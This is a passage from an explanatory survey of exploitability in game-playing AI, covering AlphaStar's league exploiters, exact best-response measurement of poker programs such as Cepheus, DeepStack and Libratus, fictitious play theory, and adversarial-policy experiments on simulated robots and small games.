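DeepMind used human data and a league of competing agents to keep AlphaStar from cycling through the same strategies, which can happen in plain self-play. It trained three main agents, one for each race, alongside nine others that existed only to find weaknesses. Three of these, the main exploiters, trained to beat the main agents. The other six, the league exploiters, looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

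Vinyals and colleagues choose opponents for a learning agent $A$ from a set of frozen players, stored copies that no longer learn. The probability of meeting player $B$ is

$$\frac{\left(1-P(A\text{ beats }B)\right)^p}{\sum_C \left(1-P(A\text{ beats }C)\right)^p},$$

where $p$ determines how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose $p=1$ and the agent beats three players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It then meets them in about 7%, 36% and 57% of these games. A rare strategy that beats the agent gets most of its attention, whereas a uniform choice would let it ignore that strategy.

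A weakness passes through the league as follows:

1. A main exploiter starts from the network that imitates human players and trains against the current main agents. While it wins less than 20% of the time, it also practises on earlier versions that are closer to its own level.
2. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league stores a frozen copy of it.
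3. The exploiter returns to its starting point and begins looking for a weakness again.
4. The main agents now meet the frozen copy. They play 35% of their games against one another's latest versions and 50% against past players, chosen with the formula above. The remaining 15% are against past exploiters and older main agents that they can no longer beat.
5. As a main agent learns to beat the copy, the formula selects it less often. If the main agent forgets how, the copy comes back.

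In 2017, OpenAI fixed one known failure of its Dota 2 bot by adding the wand Pajkatt had used to the training list. In AlphaStar's league, the attacks also adapt, because each new exploiter agent trains against main agents that have already played the last one. TLO showed Rock Paper Shotgun a game, described in *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a deliberate gap in a wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals, who led the work with David Silver, attributed this to reinforcement learning in general but especially to the exploiters.

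### How much the exploiters add

DeepMind tested the value of the exploiters by leaving them out of smaller leagues, which played on one map with Protoss on both sides:

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column compares whole leagues, with each league playing the mixture of its members that is hardest to exploit. A high figure means that this mixture can exploit other leagues without being very exploitable itself. The exploiters raised both measures, so in this case training against weaknesses also improved average strength.

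Both measures probably favour the full league. The league's score includes the exploiters, so part of the rise from 6% to 62% may come from having more specialists to choose from rather than from more robust main agents. The Elo ratings came partly from games against early agents of a full league, including its exploiters, and an agent that had trained with exploiters was more likely to have met similar opponents.

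A second experiment shows that agents with similar ratings can differ greatly in robustness. Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a league that contained only main agents. Plain self-play produced an Elo of 1,519, and mixing it with the formula above produced 1,540. But the lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46% for plain self-play and 71% for the mixture.

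The full league was also close to a repeated test of exploitability, because each new main exploiter started from the same imitation-trained network and had the same time limit. Over the 44 days, the exploiters' performance declined while the main agents' performance rose. DeepMind took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. However, these results come from a tournament among all the players, so the exploiters may also have scored worse because they had become more specialised. The main agents also improved over time against 17 strategies that DeepMind had kept out of their training.

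The same tournament shows why ratings among main agents are a poor guide to their weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. In each cycle, every player beat the next in at least 70% of games.

### Repair, strength and exploitability in the two games

Both companies' agents became much stronger within a year of losing in public, but they were already improving rapidly before the losses. The bot that beat a former world champion on 11 August 2017 won 60% of its games against the previous day's version. Neither company's history includes a less exploitable agent for comparison.

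How quickly a weakness was fixed depended on whether the agent encountered it in training. Self-play fixed the baiting problem in days because baiting came up in the bot's own games, but the wand problem remained until someone added the wand to a list. AlphaStar's exploiters automate some of this manual work, but they are limited because each one starts from human play, trains for a fixed time and then starts again.

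OpenAI's two public trials suggest that exploitability fell. Visitors in 2017 found three repeatable tricks in about 1,000 games, while the public in 2019 had one known winning streak in 7,257 games. But the later trial tested a different agent in a different game, and an attack that one person could carry out in 2017 now required five people to coordinate. AlphaStar never faced a comparable trial during its rated games, so we can't tell from its Grandmaster rating whether a determined player with hundreds of attempts could have found an equivalent of split-pushing.

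## Poker programs, whose weaknesses can be measured exactly

Nobody knows how exploitable AlphaStar was, but in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker, a computer can calculate the best response to a program's strategy. This gives the program's exact exploitability, whereas testing particular attacks gives only a lower bound.

Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. "Limit" means the rules fix the size of each bet, so a player has at most three choices: fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. Before each hand, one player must bet a set amount, the big blind, and the dealer must bet half as much.

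Researchers give results in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where a game is one hand. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb/g as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, or 750 on average. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

### The best response in a day

The simplest way to calculate a best response is to visit every state of the game once. At three billion states a second, that would take about ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced the time to just over a day on 72 processors. Their method follows only the bets and shared cards, which both players can see, and evaluates all possible private hands together at each step. It also merges hands that differ only in suit when the suit doesn't matter, and divides the work into 24,570 independent pieces.

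The players take turns as dealer, so perfect play breaks even over a pair of games. A program's exploitability is therefore just the amount that the best response wins from it on average. Johanson and colleagues measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and compared the figures with the programs' results against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant:

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) |
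|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 ± 2 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | n/a |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 |

The two rankings agree only loosely. Littlerock was the most exploitable and finished last, but Rockhopper finished first despite being more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. PULPO, the second most exploitable, lost only 9 mbb/g to Rockhopper and won the competition's other event, which rewarded programs for winning as much as possible from the whole field. Its design traded some safety for better results against weak opponents.

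The exact figures assume an attacker who knows the program's entire strategy in advance. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone without this knowledge could win 135 mbb/g from Hyperborean.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Apart from PULPO, these programs all tried to approximate a Nash equilibrium. A popular method among competitors was counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. It is a form of self-play, but it stores the strategy in a table rather than in a neural network. The table has an entry for every decision point, defined by what the player can see: their own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far.

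The algorithm keeps a running total, called regret, for each action at each decision point. An action's regret is how much better the player would have done by always choosing that action there.

1. Both players begin by choosing at random at every decision point.
2. The algorithm works out what each action would have earned if the rest of both strategies had stayed the same, and subtracts what the player's current mixture of actions earned.
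3. It multiplies the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this point if the player were trying to reach it. The word "counterfactual" refers to this "if".
4. It adds the result to the action's total.
5. In the next round of self-play (an iteration), the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, or at random if no total is positive.
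6. After the last iteration, the algorithm returns an average of all the strategies it has used.

Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors plays rock against paper and loses 1 point. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The player next chooses paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time. A learner that always adopts the best response would switch entirely to scissors and end up cycling through the three moves. If the player instead totals the regrets from every earlier round and averages its strategies at the end, the average approaches one third for each move.

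Zinkevich and colleagues prove a limit on how slowly this can happen. Let $N$ be the number of a player's decision points, $A$ the largest number of actions at any of them, $\Delta$ the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs, and $T$ the number of iterations. Each player's average regret is then at most $\Delta N\sqrt{A}/\sqrt{T}$. The exploitability of the averaged strategy, taken over both positions, equals the mean of the two players' regrets, so the same limit applies:

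$$\text{exploitability}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta N\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{T}}=\frac{C}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

If the bound is 100 mbb/g after one million iterations, it is 50 after four million and 10 after one hundred million. Each further tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many iterations.

### What the bound predicts

The formula's upper bound on exploitability depends on the game, the algorithm and the number of iterations, so measuring the program's current exploitability does not change the bound for any later iteration. Suppose the bound is 100 after a million iterations, but a best response wins only 20. After four million iterations, the bound is 50. Measured exploitability will probably have fallen too, but the theorem would allow it to rise from 20 to 50.

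The ceiling can also be far too high to be useful. The largest game that Zinkevich and colleagues solved had 57 million decision points, and they ran two billion iterations. For those numbers, the general formula gives a ceiling more than a thousand times the whole range of possible payoffs. They prove a tighter ceiling for poker, but the measured exploitability was 2.2 mbb/g, far below the general ceiling. It had been just under 13 mbb/g after 200 million iterations. If it had then fallen in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of iterations, it would have reached only about 4 mbb/g by the end of the run.

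The figure of 2.2 applies only to a simplified version of limit hold'em, called an abstraction. The full game was too big for the computers of the time, so Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands of similar strength into ten groups in each betting round and treated the hands in each group alike. The guarantee covers only opponents who use the same groups, but a real opponent can exploit differences between hands that the program treats as identical.

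Johanson and colleagues took a strategy based on the same kind of ten-group abstraction and calculated its exploitability in the real game at many stages of training. Exploitability fell quickly at first, but it was still above 200 mbb/g when further self-play began to raise it slowly and steadily. Exploitability within the abstraction continued to fall. They compared this to overfitting, in which a system keeps improving on its training material while getting worse on other material.

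A finer abstraction reduced exploitability more reliably than further iterations did. In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that, for each grouping method, exploitability fell consistently as they enlarged the abstraction, although earlier researchers had found toy games where a finer abstraction produced a far more exploitable strategy. The returns diminished in a way they considered predictable. The planned size of the next abstraction was therefore more useful for forecasting than the number of further iterations.

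### From 298 to 1 in seven years

The University of Alberta's programs provide the longest exact record. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of their 2015 article in *Science*, give each program's exploitability and its average loss to Cepheus, the program that completed the series:

| Program | Year | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
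|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

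The last column is a reasonable measure of average strength, because Cepheus plays almost perfectly and does not target its opponents' mistakes. A best response repeatedly steers the game toward those mistakes, so it wins about ten times as much as Cepheus does from most of these programs. Bowling and colleagues calculate that even a match of 100,000 games would have a margin of error of 31 mbb/g, too wide to distinguish the 2007 program from perfect play.

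Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than any earlier program in the table, yet it was 65% more exploitable than its 2008 predecessor. It solved its abstraction in separate fragments, which allowed a much finer abstraction but removed the theoretical guarantee. In 2012, CFR-BR used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011, with an algorithm that searched for the strategy least exploitable in the real game. It was only about a third as exploitable as the earlier program, but it lost at least as much to Cepheus.

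The most exploitable program did come just before the largest yearly gain in strength, when the loss fell from 18.9 to 10.8. But this is a single case, the difference has a margin of error of nearly 4, and the developers had changed their methods in the meantime.

Exploitability fell by about 23% a year between 2007 and 2011. Extrapolating that trend would have given around 49 mbb/g in 2014. Cepheus reached 0.986 mbb/g, fifty times lower, because it did not need an abstraction.

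Limit hold'em is just small enough for the kind of complete table that David Silver's guarantee for self-play assumes. After Bowling and colleagues removed symmetries, about 14 trillion decision points remained. Storing them would have taken 262 terabytes, but compression reduced this to under 11 terabytes. They also used a faster algorithm, CFR+, which goes through the entire game in every iteration and never lets a regret total fall below zero, so an action that did badly earlier can return as soon as it proves useful. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) prove an additional bound, which they describe as only a hint of why CFR+ works so well. Bowling and colleagues' calculation took 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single processor core.

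Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play is too short to prove that Cepheus is imperfect. They imagine someone who plays the best response without error for 70 years, twelve hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, which comes to about 61 million hands. If the player's true advantage is below 1 mbb/g, they would still have at least a one in twenty chance of being behind at the end.

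### No-limit poker and the local best response

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, so the game has over $10^{160}$ decision points, too many for anyone to calculate an exact best response. Until 2016, researchers mostly judged programs by their matches against one another, and the best ones looked very close. In that year's competition, the margin in each match among the top three was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g).

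Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with a simple attacker called local best response. It can consult the program's strategy, so after each action it calculates exactly how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then chooses the action that would earn the most if neither player bet again. Unlike an adversary that uses reinforcement learning, it needs no training. It makes only legal moves, so its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

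The attacker won between about 3,300 and 5,100 mbb/g from four competition programs, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. All four would have lost far less by folding every hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1, but it lost more to the attacker than Act1 did.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes this weakness to translation, the rounding of an opponent's bet to the nearest size in the program's abstraction. Lisý and Bowling's results suggest that the main cause is the grouping of cards, because the attacker won almost as much from most of the programs when it used only common bet sizes that needed little or no rounding. But translation also caused large losses. When they tested a program that did not group cards and whose abstraction had only two bet sizes, the attacker won 2,403 mbb/g from it by betting other amounts.

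The test can greatly underestimate a program's weakness when the attacker plays badly. Against the 2014 version of Hyperborean, the attacker won 574 mbb/g if it could bet in every round and 4,675 if it had to wait until the third, because early bets often made the program fold before there was much in the pot. Against the program without card grouping, an attacker using only the two bet sizes that program knew lost 536 mbb/g, although a full best response limited to the same bets would have won 90.

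### DeepStack and the same test

DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, calculates a new strategy for the current situation each time it has to act, instead of storing one for the whole game. It starts from the opponent's actual bet, so it never has to round it. To keep the new strategy consistent with its earlier play, it tracks the probability of each hand it might hold and the amount the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. It looks only a few actions ahead, and neural networks trained on millions of randomly generated poker situations estimate the value of what follows.

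Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, prove that if those estimates are off by less than $\epsilon$ and each calculation uses $T$ iterations, then

$$\text{exploitability}<k_1\epsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. The second term is the familiar square-root decline. More iterations do nothing to the first term, which falls only if the network improves. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers just a few bet sizes, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut voids the guarantee.

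The local best response attacker found nothing to exploit in DeepStack, losing between 383 and 775 mbb/g in the four settings tested. *DeepStack: Expert-Level Artificial Intelligence in Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* cautiously concluded that either the program was much less exploitable than earlier ones or a more sophisticated attacker was needed to reveal its flaws. The caution is justified, since the same attacker had lost heavily to a program with known weaknesses. Still, the settings included those that had been most damaging to the competition programs, so DeepStack did not share their most obvious faults.

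The two results came out within about a month of each other, but DeepStack had begun playing professionals in November 2016, before Lisý and Bowling, both members of its team, published their test. It was therefore not a quick fix for the weaknesses they reported. They had concluded that closely approximating perfect play in no-limit poker would require a substantially different approach. The competition programs remained as exploitable as before.

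DeepStack was also strong by ordinary standards. It won 492 mbb/g from 33 professionals over nearly 45,000 hands, almost ten times what a professional hopes to win. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the rival program Libratus, objected that these players did not specialise in two-player no-limit poker, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the leading earlier programs.

### How Libratus repaired itself overnight

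Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists over 20 days in January 2017. It began with a precomputed strategy, the blueprint, for a simplified version of the game. From the third betting round on, and sometimes earlier, it calculated a more detailed strategy during play and worked out a specific response to each bet. In the first two rounds it usually followed the blueprint and rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest size it knew. Rounding $101 to $100 costs little, but rounding $150 to $100 may cost a lot.

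A human opponent could look for bet sizes that Libratus rounded badly. To address this, Libratus collected the sizes that the four players had used most in the first betting round each day. It picked several based on how often they occurred and how far they were from any size in the blueprint. Overnight it calculated how to play after each of those bets, and in the morning it added the calculations that had converged sufficiently. The players' bets therefore helped determine which parts of the game Libratus solved next.

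Libratus did not use this information to target the players' own mistakes. Carnegie Mellon University explained that a program that tries to exploit its opponents can itself be exploited if they change strategy. Brown and Sandholm say that the overnight repairs work against any opponent. Libratus won the match by 147 mbb/g, but that margin does not separate the effect of the repairs from that of the calculations during play.

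### Why the repairs could be safe

Libratus could limit the risk that correcting one error would open up others, because poker's rules are fully known and the two-player game is zero-sum. When it recalculated its strategy for part of a hand, it let an imaginary opponent choose, for each set of cards they might hold, between accepting what those cards were worth against the blueprint and playing on against the new strategy. If playing on never earns the opponent more, the new strategy leaves no opponent better off.

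Earlier methods used deliberately high values for each hand. This guaranteed that exploitability would not rise, but it made the programs play too cautiously. Libratus instead used estimates of the true values. Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within some error of the true value, exploitability is at most twice that error above the lowest level achievable by changing how the program plays those parts of the game.

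The method was tested on smaller poker games where exploitability could be calculated exactly. Recalculating the final round with these safeguards cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in every game. Recalculating without them lowered it further in one game, but in another it made the program many times more exploitable than leaving the blueprint unchanged.

The theorem covers recalculation during play, but the overnight repairs had a separate safeguard. Adding a response to one bet size left the program's play after every other bet unchanged, so an opponent who avoided the new size gained nothing from the repair. In a neural network, by contrast, the same weights determine the response to many positions, so training on one position can change the responses to others. Some overnight repairs were riskier because Libratus calculated them by assuming that opponents would always choose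 the new bet size. It used these only if the opponent bet that amount most of the time.

Libratus repaired its response to a bet size only after one of the four players had used that size, whether or not Libratus had lost money to it. Gaps at other sizes stayed in the blueprint, however much an opponent could have won from them.

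## Small games and simulated robots: theory and controlled experiments

Counterfactual regret minimisation has an upper bound on exploitability because it keeps a table of every decision in the game. Agents that use a neural network have no such bound. To learn how training affects their weaknesses, researchers have used games small enough to repeat the same experiment many times. The theory behind those experiments starts with fictitious play.

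### Answering the average opponent

In fictitious play, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each strategy and plays the best response to those frequencies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that both players' frequencies converge to perfect play in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies.

Convergence can be slow even in a very simple game. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ, so perfect play is to show heads half the time. Suppose both players start with heads, and choose heads again whenever the opponent's record is tied. Let $x$ be the first player's heads minus tails after $t$ rounds, and $y$ the second player's. The first player copies the second's more common choice, while the second does the opposite of the first's, so the point $(x,y)$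 travels around a diamond. Its size, $|x|+|y|$, stays the same along the sides but soon settles into growing by 4 with each full circuit. A circuit takes about four times as many rounds as the size, which makes the size after $t$ rounds roughly $\sqrt{2t}$. The exploitability of the two averages, taken over both players, is then

$$\frac{|x|+|y|}{2t}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2t}}.$$

That is about 0.07 points a game after 100 rounds and 0.007 after 10,000, the same square-root pace as the bound for regret minimisation.

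Each player's average strategy improves, but the latest one is as exploitable as it was at the start. Around the 10,000th round, each player makes the same choice nearly 300 times in a row, and an opponent who knew that choice would win every time. To benefit from Robinson's result, an agent that uses a neural network therefore has to keep its old versions or train a second network to imitate them.

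It also has to find a best response each time, which is easy in matching pennies but not in a large game. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes several ways this can fail. The agent may keep cycling through the same strategies as it responds to its opponents. It may settle on a strategy that no small change improves, although a very different one would be better. Its network may also be unable to represent the best strategy.

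### The spinning top

Most games people play for pleasure reward skill but also contain non-transitive cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the strategies in these games are arranged like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of similar strength. The top is widest at middling skill, where equally strong players beat one another with different styles. It narrows toward perfect play and toward the few strategies that lose to almost everything.

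In the simplest version of the model, strategies lie in layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below. An opponent that beats an agent must therefore come from the agent's own layer or a higher one. The layers near the top are small, so a very strong agent should have few weaknesses, and only opponents of about equal strength should be able to exploit them.

The model also suggests how many opponents an agent needs in training. If the training population includes every strategy in its best layer, a new strategy that beats the whole population must come from a higher layer, because a strategy from the same layer would have to beat itself. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a form of fictitious play with a fixed number of stored opponents converges if that number is at least the size of the widest layer it has to pass through. They acknowledge that finding that size in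 a real game requires going through the entire game tree.

The first of their two pieces of evidence for the shape is a proof that very long cycles exist. Two Go players could use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, look up in a prearranged table which of them should win, and play out that result. If each places stones on half the board, they can exchange about 1,000 bits of identification, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These strategies are contrived and very weak. The proof shows that vast numbers of cycles exist somewhere below the top, but not that they become rarer near the top.

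For that, Czarnecki and colleagues used samples of strategies from nine games. Eight of the games are tiny: tic-tac-toe, a reversed version of it, Connect Four, and Go, Hex and Quoridor on boards no larger than 4×4. For each, they created about 1,000 agents by varying the search depth and random choices of standard search programs, and they included some agents that tried to lose. The ninth sample was 900 agents from AlphaStar's league.

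They measured width by computing a Nash equilibrium over all the sampled strategies, setting aside the strategies it used as the first cluster, and repeating this with the rest. In all nine samples, the clusters were largest among strategies of middling strength. In the AlphaStar sample, though, the lower half of the shape comes from the way DeepMind trained the agents. All the later agents had practised beating the earliest ones, so the earliest ones look as if they were designed to lose.

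*JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform, with the largest clusters in the middle of the rating range. This evidence is useful because it comes from real games on a full-sized board. But rating pools usually have the most players in the middle, which could explain some of the pattern.

Several other games in Czarnecki and colleagues' study did not have this shape. Some were extreme cases, such as rock-paper-scissors, which has only cycles, and an artificial game decided by Elo ratings alone, which has none. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several fields, the clusters kept growing as strength increased, because perfect play requires mixing many arrangements. Kuhn poker, a three-card teaching game, seemed to behave the same way. The hypothesis is therefore a poor guide to poker, although nobody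 has measured the shape of Texas hold'em this way.

The samples from the eight small games also contained no agent trained to beat one particular victim. In AlphaStar's league, cycles that included an exploiter outnumbered those among main agents by thousands to one, so the apparent width of the top depends heavily on whether anyone has searched for weaknesses. The hypothesis is also about strategies, and an agent's rating may not reflect its strategy's position. In the layered model, an agent that loses to a weak opponent can't be in a higher layer than that opponent, however well it does against everyone else. Czarnecki and colleagues recognise that reinforcement learning sometimes produces highly exploitable agents that satisfy the training goal, and mention the exploits people found in OpenAI Five.

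### Simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that a learned agent can lose to an opponent that barely plays the game. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each victim had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps (single decisions). The team stopped the victim's learning and trained an adversary against it for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the victim's own training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary could see how the victim acted but had no access to its network.

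They used four contests:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots on a round platform each try to stay standing after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants has the same rules but uses four-legged robots.

The clearest result came from You Shall Not Pass. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the adversary did so in 86%. The adversary fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet the runner toppled over without being touched.

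In this contest and in sumo, an opponent that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win. To test whether the adversary won by affecting what the runner saw, Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's view of its opponent to a typical starting position. This blind runner did worse against the ordinary blocker but beat the adversary 99% of the time.

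| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | First adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Blind to its opponent | 78% | At most 1% |
| Retrained against a mixture of both blockers | 57% | About 10% |

Which blocker is better depends entirely on the runner, even though the contest looks like a simple test of skill. Gleave and colleagues therefore warned against training methods that assume transitivity.

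The attack was less reliable elsewhere. In Sumo Humans an adversary that falls loses at once, so it learned to kneel in the centre. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack also worked poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that its success depends on how much of the victim's input the adversary controls. A humanoid's joint positions take 24 numbers to describe, and an ant's take only 15.

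### What retraining fixed

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner from You Shall Not Pass. Training only against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to deal with an ordinary blocker. Training against a mixture of the two protected the runner equally well, and the ordinary blocker won only somewhat more often than before.

The repair was therefore quick, but exploitability did not fall. When Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against the two retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had won against the original runner. They used a different tactic: lying flat on the ground so that the runner tripped over them.

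The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so the second weakness was there before the retraining. The first adversary had found a different way to win. A series of different successful attacks can therefore come from faults that were present from the beginning, rather than from faults that the repairs created. In that case each repair makes some progress, even if the attacker's win rate stays the same.

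Gleave and colleagues were encouraged that the second attack relied on physical contact instead of confusion. They thought repeated retraining might eventually protect the runner against a range of adversaries, and suggested training it against a growing pool of them. One round of retraining isn't enough to tell how many other attacks would work.

### Training against many opponents

Czempin and Gleave took up this suggestion. They suspected that retraining had failed because the victim had met too few kinds of adversary, so they trained a main agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting networks. The main agent practised against all of them, then they practised against it, and the cycle repeated.

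In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. Czempin and Gleave trained victims by ordinary self-play for 25 million timesteps, then trained each adversary for up to 50 million. On average, an adversary started to outscore its victim after fewer than 15 million timesteps of its own training. The results varied widely, and some victims were hard to attack even though they differed from the others only in their random starting point, so one successful attack on one agent is weak evidence about the training method that produced it.

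They then used populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger populations generally made the attack take longer, though the trend was noisy. The main agent trained for 25 million timesteps in every case, so the gain came from the opponents it had played. But every opponent trained for as long as the main agent did, so a population of 80 needed 81 times as many timesteps in total as ordinary self-play.

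In the second game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Two opponents were enough to stop adversaries from doing better than an ordinary self-play opponent, and adding more brought no significant improvement. A forecast based on population size would have been roughly right for Laser Tag but wrong for Simple Push.

Simple Push also provided a cleaner test of the idea that victims with more inputs are easier to attack, because humanoid and ant wrestlers differ in their whole bodies as well as in their number of inputs. In the original version of Simple Push, the attack produced no successful adversary. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel through which the players could send each other one of 50 symbols. The symbols had no effect on movement or scoring, yet adversaries now succeeded. A victim can therefore become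 exploitable just by observing something its opponent controls.

### How much of a weakness an attack finds

These experiments measure exploitability by training an attacker, so their results depend on how good the attacker is. Timbers and colleagues tested their learned attacker in Leduc poker, which uses six cards, and Liar's Dice. Both games are small enough to calculate the true best response. Against simple victims, the attacker achieved between 86% and nearly 100% of the available gain.

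In a larger poker game, the learned attacker and the local best response attacker each missed weaknesses that the other found. Against a player who always called, local best response found 99% of the true exploitability, while the learned attacker found 69%. Against a player who chose at random, local best response found 65% and the learned attacker found 99%. An agent that resists one of these attacks may still lose heavily to the other.

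Timbers and colleagues also give an example of training that did not reduce exploitability. They trained an agent on each of the two small games for 100,000 episodes, using a standard reinforcement learning method that isn't known to produce robust play in games with hidden information. Both agents ended up slightly more exploitable than a player who chooses at random. In Leduc poker, a nearly perfect opponent won 0.72 points a hand from the trained agent, while a best response would have won about 2.4, so judging the agent by that match would have missed most of its weakness.

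In chess and Go, where no exact figure is available, they used the same approach against their own version of AlphaZero and learned to exploit it.

### Six training methods under the same attack

Ding compared six ways of training an agent, each for 50,000 episodes. The first two are self-play and fictitious self-play. Neural fictitious self-play adds a second network that imitates the agent's own past play. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, keeps a set of past strategies and trains a new one against their equilibrium mixture. Nash-DQN estimates the value of every pair of moves in the current position and solves the resulting small game to decide how to mix its own moves. The last method trains Nash-DQN alongside an exploiter.

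Ding then froze each agent and trained a new attacker against it. The figures below are the attacker's best average score, so lower is better for the victim. The first two games are randomly generated, and the rest are video games.

| Game | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | Neural fictitious self-play | PSRO | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN with exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, small | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
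| Random, larger | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Slime Volley | −0.10 | 0.32 | 0.64 | −0.76 | −0.40 | −0.82 |
| Boxing | 99.5 | 93.7 | 24.5 | 66.9 | −90.3 | 28.3 |
| Double Dunk | 3.80 | 5.92 | 0.45 | 6.96 | −0.54 | 1.37 |
| Pong | 4.21 | 5.20 | 4.24 | 4.69 | −3.34 | −1.52 |
| Tennis | 4.18 | 2.36 | 2.64 | 2.94 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| Surround | 1.78 | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 1.46 |

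Agents trained for the same number of episodes ranged from almost completely exploitable to apparently safe. In Boxing, self-play sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner. This worked well enough against ordinary opponents, which might never find the agent, but once the attacker learned to reach the corner, it won almost every available point.

Robinson's proof guaranteed little within this budget. Fictitious self-play was less exploitable than plain self-play in five of the eight games and more exploitable in three. Adding an exploiter to Nash-DQN helped in only two games, although exploiters had clearly improved AlphaStar's league.

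A negative score means the attacker failed to find a best response, because the video games treat both players alike and a true best response would never score below zero. An attacker that loses by 90 points at Boxing has learned very little, so its failure is weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit. When Ding gave the attackers five times as many episodes in five of the video games, the Nash-DQN agents remained hard to exploit in four, but not in Double Dunk. The comparison also counts episodes rather than computing time, so it doesn't reflect that Nash-DQN is slower to train because it solves a small game at every step.

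### Removing the victim's moves

Unlike the adversaries discussed so far, the one in *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) changes the rules by deleting some of the victim's legal moves. It learns which move to delete in each situation while the victim keeps training with the remaining moves. A failed motor in a robot or a disabled software function would have a similar effect.

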